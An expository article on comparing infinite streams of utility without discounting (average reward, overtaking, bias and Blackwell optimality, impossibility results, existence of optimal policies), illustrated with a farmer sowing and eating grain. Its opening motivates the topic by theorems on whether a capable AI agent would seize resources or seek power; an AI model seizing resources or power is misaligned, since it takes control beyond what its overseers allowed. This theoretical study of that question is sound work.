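# Undiscounted total utility over infinite horizons: whether a best policy exists and what follows about seizing resources

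## What does it mean to add up utility without discounting?

Theorists in economics, planning and reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn by trial which actions earn a high score) often model an agent that acts repeatedly over a long time. To rank the agent's options, they need a rule for comparing whole courses of events. The simplest rule is the undiscounted total, which gives each time step a number, its utility, and adds the numbers up, so that a step a thousand years from now counts exactly as much as the next one. This works well over a fixed number of steps. If time has no end, the sum often has no finite value, and it is then unclear whether any way of acting is best. This matters in AI safety because several theorems bear on whether a capable artificial agent would seize resources or seek power. These theorems are based on different rules for scoring the agent's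 future, and a result that holds under one rule may fail under another.

### A farmer with three sacks of grain

Suppose a farmer has three sacks of grain in the barn. Each season the farmer either sows, which adds one sack to the barn, or eats some sacks. The farmer is the agent, sowing and eating are the actions, and each season is one time step. The state describes the situation at one moment, which here is the number of sacks in the barn. The number of sacks the farmer eats in a season is the per-step utility, called reward in reinforcement learning. A history is the record of states and actions over the whole period. The horizon is the number of steps that count towards the score, such as three seasons or infinitely many.

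A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it can reach. One policy is "Eat three sacks when the barn holds five, and otherwise sow." A farmer who starts with three sacks and follows it sows twice and then eats three. Under the policy "Eat two sacks when the barn holds three, and otherwise sow," the same farmer eats at once and sows afterwards. Chance plays no part here, so each policy yields one history and amounts to a plan. If one sowing in ten failed, a policy would yield many possible histories, and the farmer would compare policies by expected value, the average score weighted by probability.

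The farm is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a property of the model, not of the thing it describes. If the soil became less fertile after two sowings, the number of sacks would no longer be enough to predict the next harvest, but a state that also recorded the soil's condition would be enough.

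There are at least three ways to score what the farmer does. Final-state utility depends only on the state in which the history ends; in this example, it is the number of sacks left in the barn. The undiscounted total is the sum of the per-step utilities, u₀ + u₁ + u₂. The discounted total is u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. Setting γ = 1 gives the undiscounted total.

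| | Sow first | Eat first |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks in the barn | 3, 4, 5, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 3 |
| Per-step utility | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Final-state utility | 2 | 3 |
| Undiscounted total | 3 | 2 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | 2.43 | 2 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.8 | 1.92 | 2 |

Eating first is better by final-state utility but worse by the undiscounted total. With discounting, it is better again if γ is below about 0.816, where 3γ² = 2. So the better choice depends on how much the agent discounts. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, using a choice between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps. They argue that for the usual learning algorithms, changing γ changes the problem the algorithm solves.

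Final-state utility is more closely related to the undiscounted total than the table suggests. Suppose the per-step utility were the change in the barn's contents instead of the grain eaten. Sowing first would then earn +1, +1 and −3. These add up to −1, the difference between the two sacks at the end and the three at the start, because all the intermediate states cancel. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) identifies the preferences that take this form as those of an agent to whom only the start and the end of a history matter. The cancellation requires equal weights and generally fails once γ drops below 1. The sum also measures growth in the stock rather than the grain the farmer eats over the years, so a theorem about one does not automatically hold for the other.

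### Why utilities need not add up across time

The claim that rational agents maximise expected utility does not imply that they must add up utility over time. The standard argument for expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences contain no cycles, that mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change their ranking, and that for any lottery ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. An agent with such preferences acts as if it assigned a number to each outcome and maximised the expected number.

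Here an outcome is an entire history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that the four assumptions by themselves let every history have its own number, unrelated to the numbers of histories that share most of its steps. An agent with such preferences may have to consult its whole past before it acts. Boutilier and colleagues likewise begin with a value function over complete histories and treat additivity as a further, restrictive assumption. Their office robot has goals that a sum over its ordinary states cannot express, such as never letting mail sit in the mailroom for more than ten minutes. Adding clocks to the state can fix this, but it makes the model much larger. Habits cause a similar problem. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which consuming more today changes what the same future consumption is worth, so a farmer used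 to feasting may get less from two sacks than a frugal one does.

Any utility over histories can be written as a sum of rewards if each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines the reward for a step as the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. These differences always sum to the right total. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) states the matching theorem for finite horizons: preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions exactly when some undiscounted sum of such rewards represents them. Additivity in this weak sense adds no restriction, so the substantial assumption is that a step's utility depends on that step alone.

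Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach that stronger form in two stages. First they add memorylessness, which means that the agent ranks futures from a given state the same way whatever path led there. The utility of a history then equals the reward of its first step plus a multiplier times the utility of the rest, and the multiplier can differ from step to step. To remove the multipliers and get a plain sum, they need a stricter condition, which they call additivity.

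All of this assumes that the agent can compare any two histories. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this assumption among the hidden drawbacks of stating goals as rewards, since a person may hold two values that can't be ranked on a common scale.

### Equal weights or declining ones

The classic case for weighting all times equally is moral. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that when someone lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness, though he allowed that effects on later people are less certain. Frank Ramsey took the same view in "A Mathematical Theory of Saving" (1928), where he worked out how much a nation should save if it does not discount later enjoyments, and attributed such discounting to weak imagination. Both were writing about a society's welfare, which leaves open whether an individual or a machine has any duty to weigh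 its own moments equally.

Other economists have rejected this source for the weights. In *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, Koopmans describes a school, including Bauer, that bases the balance between present and future generations on the savings decisions of people now alive. This approach follows what savers want, but people not yet born have no part in setting the balance because they cannot save.

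In computer science the usual reason for discounting is mathematical. If the utility at each step is at most M, the discounted total can never exceed M/(1 − γ), however long the process runs. For γ = 0.9, that limit is 10M. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, adds that discounting guarantees convergence for the standard methods of computing values. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack". The criticism seems fair on this point, because making a sum easier to handle is no evidence that later utility is worth less, and there are other ways to keep the sum finite. For instance, if the agent has a goal it can reach, the modeller can let it stop there and accrue nothing afterwards.

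A better reason to discount is that the process might end. Suppose a flood destroys the farm with probability 0.2 after each season. The farm reaches its third season with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the expected undiscounted total from sowing first is 0.64 × 3 = 1.92, the same as the discounted figure for γ = 0.8. The farmer still gives full weight to every season that arrives. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (2025) uses this equivalence to argue that the undiscounted criterion is more general, because one can turn any discounted problem into an undiscounted one by adding a dead-end state that the process enters with probability 1 − γ at each step. Sidgwick could accept this sort of discounting. But it fits a constant γ only if the risk is constant and beyond the agent's control. If the farmer can build a dam, the model must include the flood.

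Two other reasons for discounting are weaker. Boutilier and colleagues mention the economist's point that one can invest an early reward. On the farm, sowing already represents investment, so discounting the grain for the same reason would count the benefit twice. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that people and animals seem to prefer immediate rewards. Even if they do, that does not show that they discount by a fixed factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) cites a 2002 review of the evidence on human choice that found little empirical support for the standard discounted model.

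### Koopmans's axioms

The most ambitious defence of discounting derives it from conditions that do not mention impatience. Tjalling Koopmans gave the first such derivation in 1960, for numerical utilities over endless streams of consumption with no element of chance. His central condition, stationarity, is that if two streams have the same first period, deleting that period and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged. He also required that utility respond smoothly to changes in the stream, that the first period matter, and that there be a best and a worst stream. If, in addition, what happens in some periods never affects the ranking of what happens in the others, utility must be a discounted sum with a constant γ strictly between 0 and 1.

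A short calculation shows why γ cannot equal 1. Stationarity and additivity together make the utility of a stream equal to the utility of its first period plus γ times the utility of the rest. Suppose a stream is worth 1 in every period. Deleting the first period leaves the same stream, so its utility U satisfies U = 1 + γU, which gives U = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 1 the equation becomes U = 1 + U, which no real number satisfies. Impatience therefore follows from requiring every endless stream to have a real number as its utility, which looks like a purely technical requirement. Someone who finds Sidgwick's principle more compelling than this requirement can keep the principle and accept that some streams have no real-valued utility.

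### When recent axioms permit γ = 1

Newer work on reward extends this approach to agents that face chance and make choices, and it divides at the same point. Pitis starts from seven axioms, the four behind expected utility plus three about planning. Under one of the three, actions the agent never gets to take are irrelevant. Another, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its plans the same way before and after it takes the next step. Pitis uses the seven axioms to derive a utility equal to a reward plus a factor times the expected utility of what follows. The factor may vary with the state and the action, and may even exceed 1.

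The remaining axiom, horizon continuity, limits that freedom. Suppose the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches permanently to another. As n grows, the utility of doing so must approach the utility of never switching. Equal weights satisfy this axiom in a process that is sure to end, because a late enough switch changes nothing. They generally violate it in a process that never ends, because everything after the switch still counts in full. Pitis proves that the undiscounted total satisfies all seven axioms in episodic tasks, which terminate, but for continuing tasks the proof covers only totals discounted by a fixed γ below 1.

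Bowling and colleagues are more permissive. To the four expected-utility axioms they add temporal γ-indifference, which sets how much it matters when a step delays everything after it. Suppose a fair coin decides between a good history worth 10 and a poor one worth 1, and the farmer must put an idle season, worth nothing, before one of them. With γ = 0.8, delaying the good history gives an expected (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5, while delaying the poor one gives (10 + 0.8)/2 = 5.4. With γ = 1, both give 5.5, so an agent that does not discount does not care which history is delayed. Bowling and colleagues prove that their axioms hold with γ = 1 exactly when preferences satisfy the additivity condition of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh.

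This result does not require the process to end, because Bowling and colleagues define preferences only over finite histories and never assign a number to an infinite one. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the agent always weakly prefers the history so far under the first. They describe this as one simple way among several to handle infinite sequences, and Abel and Ho agree that it is "just one choice" in the newest review of this work, *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). The axioms therefore allow γ = 1 over an endless future, but only if policies are compared in this way rather than by the total value of that future.

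The first policy yields three sacks to eat every four seasons, and the second yields two every three. If the farmer follows either policy forever, the total grows without limit, so comparing totals doesn't show which policy is better. We therefore need to ask whether an agent that weighs all times equally has a best policy and, if it does, what the agent does with resources under that policy.

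## How can policies be compared when their totals are infinite?

Under the five-sack policy, the farmer eats three sacks whenever the barn holds five, and under the three-sack policy, two whenever it holds three. Economists and mathematicians have proposed several replacements for the total to rank policies like these, and the replacements sometimes produce different rankings.

### How the total fails

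The more common failure is divergence. If a policy keeps earning utility that doesn't shrink towards zero, its running total grows without limit. Naik and colleagues give routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre as examples of tasks that never end. A rule that ranks any infinite total above any finite one would favour a farmer who eats regularly over one who empties the barn in the first season and never eats again. It would also make all policies with infinite totals tie, so eating one sack a century would be as good as eating one every other season. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, allow no comparison in which either total is infinite.

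The total can also be undefined when the running totals stay bounded. Suppose a farmer borrows a sack of grain each spring and eats it, which is worth 1, then goes hungry each autumn to repay it, which is worth −1. The running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, so they never settle on a value. Grouping the terms does not help, because (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … gives 0, while 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … gives 1.

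The replacements start from two quantities that are always finite when per-step utilities are bounded. The running total U(T) is the sum of the utilities of the first T steps, and V(γ) is the discounted total with γ below 1. Each replacement is based on what happens as T grows without limit or as γ rises towards 1. Where chance plays a part, U(T) and V(γ) are expected values.

### Average utility per step

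The average utility per step, also called the gain, is g = lim U(T)/T as T goes to infinity. Ronald Howard studied it in 1960. On the farm, it is 3/4 for the five-sack policy and 2/3 for the three-sack policy, so the five-sack policy is better.

This limit need not exist. If an agent earns 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, the average swings forever between about 1/3 and 2/3. In a finite MDP, the limit always exists if the policy picks its action from the present state alone. For other policies, theorists usually take the limit inferior, which is the lower end of the swing.

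The larger drawback is that the average ignores everything an agent earns in finite time, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. For example, the streams 1, 1, 1, … and −1000, 1, 1, … have the same long-run average. The second stream's average after T steps is (T − 1001)/T, which is −0.001 after a thousand steps, about 0.999 after a million, and 1 in the limit.

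Even an infinite loss can leave the average unchanged. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step except steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and the other perfect squares, when it earns nothing. After T steps it has lost about √T, which grows without limit, but the loss per step, √T/T, shrinks to zero, so the average is still 1. The average is also 0 whenever the total is finite, so a farmer who eats three sacks and then nothing ties with one who never eats.

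Naik and colleagues regard the average's indifference to the start as a merit. A long-lived agent may never return to its starting states, so they see no reason to give those states special weight. They also value the average because it ranks any two policies, whereas under discounting one policy may be worth more than another from some states and less from others. This matters when the agent must choose from a limited family of policies, such as those a given neural network can express, because the family may contain no policy that is best from every state. They show that weighting each state's discounted value by the share of time the agent spends there gives the same ranking as the average, whatever γ is.

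The argument about starting states is convincing for a server that will route packets for years, because nothing in its first minute matters much. It is weaker when the opening loss is large, because someone bears a loss of 1000 whether or not the agent ever returns to that state.

### Overtaking

Comparing running totals directly makes the opening loss count again. Policy 1 overtakes policy 2 if its running total is ahead from some step N onwards, so that U₁(T) > U₂(T) for every T ≥ N. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi introduced the idea in 1965 in the theory of economic growth. Bowling and colleagues' rule for endless futures is similar, but requires only that the better policy's total is never behind from some step onwards.

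The steady stream is 1001 ahead of the disaster stream after one step and keeps that lead, so it overtakes the disaster stream. On the farm, the five-sack policy takes longer to establish a lead. It is behind for the last time after 22 seasons, with 15 sacks eaten against 16. The two policies are level at 24 sacks after 34 seasons, and the five-sack policy stays ahead from the 35th season on.

Overtaking leaves some pairs of streams unranked. One example is the alternating stream 1, −2, 2, −2, 2, … and the zero stream 0, 0, 0, …. The alternating stream's running totals are 1, −1, 1, −1, …, so it is ahead after every odd number of steps and behind after every even number, and neither stream overtakes the other. Their long-run averages also tie, because the alternating stream's running total stays between −1 and 1, so its average utility per step tends to zero. This pair can arise in a very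 small model where the agent chooses once between resting forever and entering a loop of two states worth −2 and 2.

Economists have weakened the definition in several ways. Under the catching-up criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if any deficit in its running total shrinks to nothing, that is, if lim inf [U₁(T) − U₂(T)] ≥ 0. The stream ½, ¼, ⅛, … is behind the stream 1, 0, 0, … at every step, but its deficit halves each time, so the two are equally good. This agrees with their infinite totals, which are both 1. In Cai and Nitta's *Treating the Future Equally*, the usual test for a strict ranking is whether the limit of the summed differences is above zero.

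William Brock proposed a still weaker notion in 1970. A policy is weakly maximal if no rival eventually stays ahead of it by some fixed margin. The alternating stream and the zero stream are both weakly maximal when compared with each other, so a policy can be weakly maximal without beating or matching every rival. The notion is useful in growth models where no policy catches up with all its rivals.

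Another remedy, which Arthur Veinott proposed in 1966, is to average the running totals before comparing them. For the alternating stream, these averages are 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5, …, which approach 0, so the stream ties with the zero stream.

### Bias and Blackwell optimality

A policy's bias h is the sum of what remains after subtracting its average utility g from the utility of every step: h = (u₀ − g) + (u₁ − g) + (u₂ − g) + …. If this sum oscillates, h is the average of its running totals, as in Veinott's remedy. A policy is bias-optimal if it has the best average and, among the policies with that average, the largest h. Zanon, Gros and Palladino (2021) explain in *Stability-Constrained Markov Decision Processes Using MPC* that the average leaves out what happens before a policy reaches its long-run behaviour, and that bias was introduced to account for it. They minimise costs instead of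 maximising utility. The steady stream has bias 0 and the disaster stream −1001, so the steady stream is better. The alternating and zero streams still tie, because both have average 0 and bias 0.

Both numbers appear in David Blackwell's 1962 paper on dynamic programming. For a policy that depends only on the present state of a finite MDP, he showed that

V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + h + e(γ),

where e(γ) approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. Close to 1 the term g/(1 − γ) is enormous, so a policy with a higher average is worth more. If two policies share the same average, the difference in bias decides unless that is zero too, and then the verdict depends on e(γ).

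Blackwell's own criterion uses all of this information. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if there is some γ₀ below 1 such that, for every γ from γ₀ up to but not including 1, no other policy has a higher discounted total from any state. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore bias-optimal and average-optimal, but the converse fails. The discounted total of the alternating stream is

1 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

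This is about 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. It tends to 0 as γ approaches 1 but is positive for every γ below 1, so by Blackwell's criterion the alternating stream is better than the zero stream.

The flood from the farm example shows why. If the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, then V(γ) is the expected running total when it ends. The alternating stream's total is 1 if the process ends after an odd number of steps and −1 if it ends after an even number. An odd number is slightly more likely, because the process is more likely to end after one step than after two, after three than after four, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the probabilities are 52.6% for odd and 47.4% for even. The difference shrinks as the flood becomes rarer but never reaches zero.

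Blackwell optimality therefore favors earlier rewards. The streams 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 0, … contain the same utilities, so any rule that weighs all times equally must rank them as equal. Their discounted totals are 1 and γ, so Blackwell's criterion ranks the first stream strictly higher. Sidgwick would have rejected that preference. The preference is much milder than ordinary discounting, however, because it only breaks ties between streams with the same average and bias.

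Veinott arranged these criteria on a single scale in 1969. A policy is n-discount optimal if its advantage over any other policy, divided by (1 − γ)ⁿ, never has a negative limit as γ approaches 1. Setting n = −1 gives average optimality, and n = 0 gives bias optimality. The alternating stream beats the zero stream at n = 1, where its advantage divided by 1 − γ is 1/(1 + γ), which approaches 1/2. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, Veinott showed that a policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is n-discount optimal with n equal to the number of states. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) reduces the required n to roughly the square root of the number of states when the rewards are integers of limited size.

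Overtaking and Blackwell optimality can contradict each other, but only when the lead shrinks to zero. For example, the stream 0, 1.1, −0.09, −0.009, … has running totals 0, 1.1, 1.01, 1.001, …, while the stream 1, 0, 0, … has a running total of 1 at every step. The first stream is ahead from the second step on, so it overtakes. But its leads of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on add up to only about 0.11, less than its deficit of 1 after the first step. Its expected running total at the time of the flood is therefore lower for every γ. If the lead instead stays above some fixed positive margin, the later steps outweigh any early deficit once γ is close enough to 1, and the two criteria agree.

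| Stream A | Stream B | Average | Overtaking | Bias | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sack policy | Three-sack policy | A | A | A | A |
| 1, 1, 1, … | −1000, 1, 1, … | tie | A | A | A |
| 1, −2, 2, −2, … | 0, 0, 0, … | tie | neither | tie | A |
| 1, 0, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, … | tie | neither | tie | A |
| 0, 1.1, −0.09, −0.009, … | 1, 0, 0, … | tie | A | tie | B |

### How close to 1 must the discount factor be?

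Fast, well-understood methods exist for discounted problems, so the obvious way to find a Blackwell-optimal policy is to solve a discounted problem with γ near 1. For a farmer who starts with three sacks and must choose between the two policies, γ must be above about 0.926 for the five-sack policy to have the larger discounted total. The three-sack policy has the larger total below that value.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define this threshold for a whole model. Their Blackwell discount factor is the smallest number such that, for every γ between it and 1, the policies that are optimal under discounting are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. They prove that every finite MDP has one below 1. If a policy depends only on the present state, its value from each state is found by solving a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two such policies from a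 given state are therefore either equal for every γ or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many such policies and states, there is some γ below 1 beyond which no two values cross and the policies' ranking from each state stays the same.

They also correct the common mistake of taking the threshold to be the point from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Other policies may still tie with it above that point. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions worth 1, 6γ − 8γ², and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The action worth 1 is the only Blackwell-optimal one, and it is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third action is also worth exactly 1, so a program that solves the discounted problem there might return that action instead. The true threshold is 3/4, because above it the other two actions are both worth less than 1. They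 also show that, even with only two policies, the better one can change any number of times as γ rises, so an answer that stays the same over a range of discount factors may still change at higher ones.

To use the threshold, one needs an upper bound on it. Grand-Clément and Petrik derived one in 2023 from a number-theoretic limit on how close together two distinct roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can be. Their bound is very conservative. For a model with two states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it shows only that the threshold is below about 1 − 1/25,700,000.

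*Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) improves the bound on −log(1 − γ), roughly the number of nines in the discount factor, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of states. Allamigeon and colleagues obtain the sharpest bounds so far by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. They prove that the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ is at least 1/(4WMⁿ⁻¹B) at the threshold. Here n is the number of states, W bounds the size of the rewards, M is the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and B is the largest binomial coefficient of order n + 1. For the same two-state model, this gives ρ ≥ 1/12, so any γ above 12/13 is enough.

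Allamigeon and colleagues also construct larger models where the threshold is extremely close to 1, so no proof can place it well below 1 for all such models. In one of them, the agent can rest forever at utility 0 or lose 1 unit of utility to make an attempt. An attempt succeeds if the agent clears n − 1 hurdles in a row, each with probability 1/M, and a failure sends it back to the start. Success brings utility 1 at every later step. With ten hurdles and a one-in-ten chance at each, the agent needs ten billion attempts on average to succeed. A Blackwell-optimal agent keeps trying, but a discounting agent does so only if its γ is within about one ten-billionth of 1.

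Finding a policy with the best average can be much easier than finding a Blackwell-optimal one. In models without chance, 1/(1 − γ) need only exceed 8Wn³, according to a 1996 result of Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson that Allamigeon and colleagues report. With ten states (n = 10) and rewards no larger than 1 (W = 1), any γ above 1 − 1/8000 is enough. Even in these models, the 1/(1 − γ) needed for Blackwell optimality can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of states.

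All of these bounds assume that the rewards and probabilities are fractions of limited complexity. An agent that chooses between 1 now and 1 + δ at the next step should wait only if γ exceeds 1/(1 + δ), which approaches 1 as δ shrinks. Naik and colleagues add that a learning agent can't calculate the threshold because it doesn't know the model, and that most learning algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1. A designer therefore can't assume that a familiar value such as 0.99 makes an agent behave as if it did not discount.

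### Why no formula ranks every stream

The criteria so far leave some streams unranked, treat very different streams as ties, or favour earlier rewards. Economists have studied whether a complete ranking of all endless streams can avoid these faults, with generations in place of time steps. They usually impose two conditions. The Pareto condition requires that a stream be better overall if it is at least as good as another at every step and better at some step. Finite anonymity, a precise version of treating all times alike, requires that rearranging the utilities of finitely many steps make no difference, so that 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, … tie.

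Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no complete ranking can satisfy both the Pareto condition and finite anonymity while also being continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps when the utilities at all steps change only slightly. Basu and Mitra (2003) showed in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* that even without continuity, no method of scoring each stream with a real number satisfies both conditions.

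The proof creates more gaps between scores than can fit on the number line. Let r₁, r₂, r₃, and so on be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let the stream S(p) have utility 1 at step t if rₜ is less than p, and 0 otherwise. Let S⁺(p) be the same stream with one of its zeros changed to 1. By the Pareto condition, S⁺(p) scores higher than S(p), which leaves a gap between their scores.

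Take a larger real number q. S(q) has a 1 wherever S(p) does, and infinitely many more, because infinitely many fractions lie between p and q. By finite anonymity, moving the extra 1 in S⁺(p) to one of those additional steps doesn't change its score. S(q) is at least as good as the rearranged sequence at every step and better at some, so it scores higher than S⁺(p). The gap for p therefore lies entirely below the gap for q. Since no two gaps overlap and each contains a fraction, every real number between 0 and 1 would need a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

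Diamond's theorem follows from this one. If the ranking were continuous, every stream would be exactly as good as some constant stream, and that constant level would be a score of the kind Basu and Mitra rule out. Koopmans saw the difficulty in 1960, writing that "there is not enough room in the set of real numbers" to label every level of satisfaction (quoted in Cai and Nitta). In *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) extend the result to von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion, proving that no real-valued score preserves it.

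One could instead give up scores and ask only for an order. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete orders satisfying both conditions exist, but his proof does not produce one. The hyperreal numbers that Cai and Nitta use to compare infinite totals show why this is a problem. A hyperreal number is represented by a sequence of ordinary numbers. Comparing two of them requires a free ultrafilter, a rule that classifies every set of positions as either large or negligible. One stream is then better than another if its running total is higher on a large set of steps. The ultrafilter must count either the odd steps or the even steps as large, but nothing about the streams determines which. The alternating stream beats the zero stream if the odd steps are large and loses to it if the even steps are.

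In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007), Zame showed that this kind of arbitrariness is unavoidable. He proved that the existence of a complete, transitive order satisfying both conditions can be neither proved nor refuted from the axioms used in almost all of formal economics, and that even if such an order exists, nobody can explicitly describe it. Luc Lauwers reached a similar conclusion in *Ordering Infinite Utility Streams Comes at the Cost of a Non-Ramsey Set* (2010), showing that from any such order one can build a non-Ramsey set, whose existence depends on the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many choices without a rule for making them. In a correction to Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen found a counterexample to its first theorem, but they report that the other results, which form its core, are unaffected.

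### Choosing within one finite model

An agent with a single finite model doesn't have to rank every conceivable stream. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies that pick a definite action from the present state alone. The agent can score any finite list of policies by numbering them in order of rank, so it avoids the shortage of real numbers that Basu and Mitra's proof relies on.

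In a model without chance, an explicit order satisfies both conditions. Each of these policies eventually repeats a cycle, so one can rank their streams by average and then by bias. Rearranging finitely many steps changes neither the average nor the bias. A stream that is never worse and sometimes better has either a higher average or the same average and a higher bias. An agent that cares about timing only as much as these conditions allow can use this order and treat the remaining ties, such as the one between the alternating and zero streams, as real.

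The theorems still apply to scores for policies that depend on the whole past. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between utility 0 and utility 1. Some history-dependent policy then produces each of the streams in Basu and Mitra's proof, so no real-valued score can rank all the agent's policies and satisfy both conditions. But the agent only needs one policy that is at least as good as all the others, and the Pareto condition alone identifies that policy as taking the 1 every time. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in finite MDPs, for each of the discounted, average and Blackwell criteria, some policy that depends only on the present state is optimal, so the agent loses nothing by considering only such policies.

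This reasoning requires a finite model, but the farm has infinitely many states because the barn can hold any number of sacks. For every policy that waits for a certain number of sacks before eating, there is another that waits for one more.

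## When does a best policy exist?

A finite model, unlike the farm, has finitely many states and finitely many actions in each. In such a model, a best policy exists whenever every policy's undiscounted total is finite.

The proof builds on Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), which treated γ = 1 as the limit of discounted problems. Every finite model has a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is at least as good as any other policy for every γ near 1. If the totals converge, Abel's theorem implies that each policy's discounted total approaches its undiscounted total as γ rises to 1, so the Blackwell-optimal policy is also at least as good as any other in the limit. This result is Theorem 7.1.9 in Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994). Hordijk's *Convergent Dynamic Programming* (1975) had already proved a version of it by a different method.

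Requiring finite totals excludes many cases. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, prove that under this requirement an agent's expected utility must be zero in any state it keeps returning to forever, since otherwise the visits would add up to an infinite gain or loss. All the utility must come from states the agent eventually leaves for good, which rules out the farmer who eats three sacks every four seasons forever.

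Modellers usually keep totals finite by including an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every step is worth zero. *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991) traces this kind of model to Eaton and Zadeh, who in 1962 studied how to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time. The state consisted of the pursuer's and target's positions, and the process ended when they met. An absorbing state does not guarantee finite totals, because the agent might earn utility forever without entering it. In the pursuit problem, every step before interception added to the total time, so any policy with some chance of never catching the target had an infinite expected time.

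In other tasks, the agent receives utility only once. Lee and Ryu's example is training large language models on human feedback or on answers that a program can check, where the model receives a single finite reward at the end.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score an agent by its undiscounted total reward across many computable environments, including only those where rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1. One environment might give rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while another gives nothing for a million steps and then gives 1. Any preference for early reward is then part of the environment, so nobody has to choose a γ. The bound makes every total finite, but a best policy may still not exist because some of these environments have infinitely many states.

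### When waiting costs nothing

Even in a finite model, removing the discount makes a best policy harder to recognise. For example, an agent with one state and two actions can either take a prize worth 1, which ends the process, or wait one step and receive 0. Taking the prize at once is a best policy, since no policy can earn more than 1.

The standard way to find such a policy is the optimality equation, also called Bellman's equation. It sets the value V of a state equal to the most that any action offers there, counting both the immediate utility and the discounted value of the next state. Here it is

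V = max(1, γV).

If γ is below 1, the only solution is V = 1. Taking the prize is worth 1 and waiting is worth γ, so the agent takes it. If γ = 1, V = 1 is still a solution, but waiting is also worth 1 because the agent can take the prize later. An agent that breaks this tie by waiting at every step gets nothing. The equation also no longer determines V, since every V ≥ 1 satisfies V = max(1, V).

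If the agent takes the prize with a fixed probability p at each step, the probability that it is still waiting after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. For any p above 0, this shrinks to 0 as n grows. The undiscounted total is therefore 1 for any positive p, however small, and 0 when p is 0. With discounting, the value is p/(1 − γ(1 − p)), which falls smoothly to 0 as p does.

| Probability of taking the prize at each step | Value, γ = 1 | Value, γ = 0.99 |
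|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.917 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.503 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hordijk's test for an optimal policy explains the failure. A policy is conserving if each of its actions attains the maximum in the optimality equation. It is equalizing if the expected value still available at step n tends to zero as n grows. A policy is optimal exactly when it is both. Always waiting is conserving but not equalizing, because a prize worth 1 remains available forever. With discounting and bounded utilities, every policy is equalizing, because the value available n steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ.

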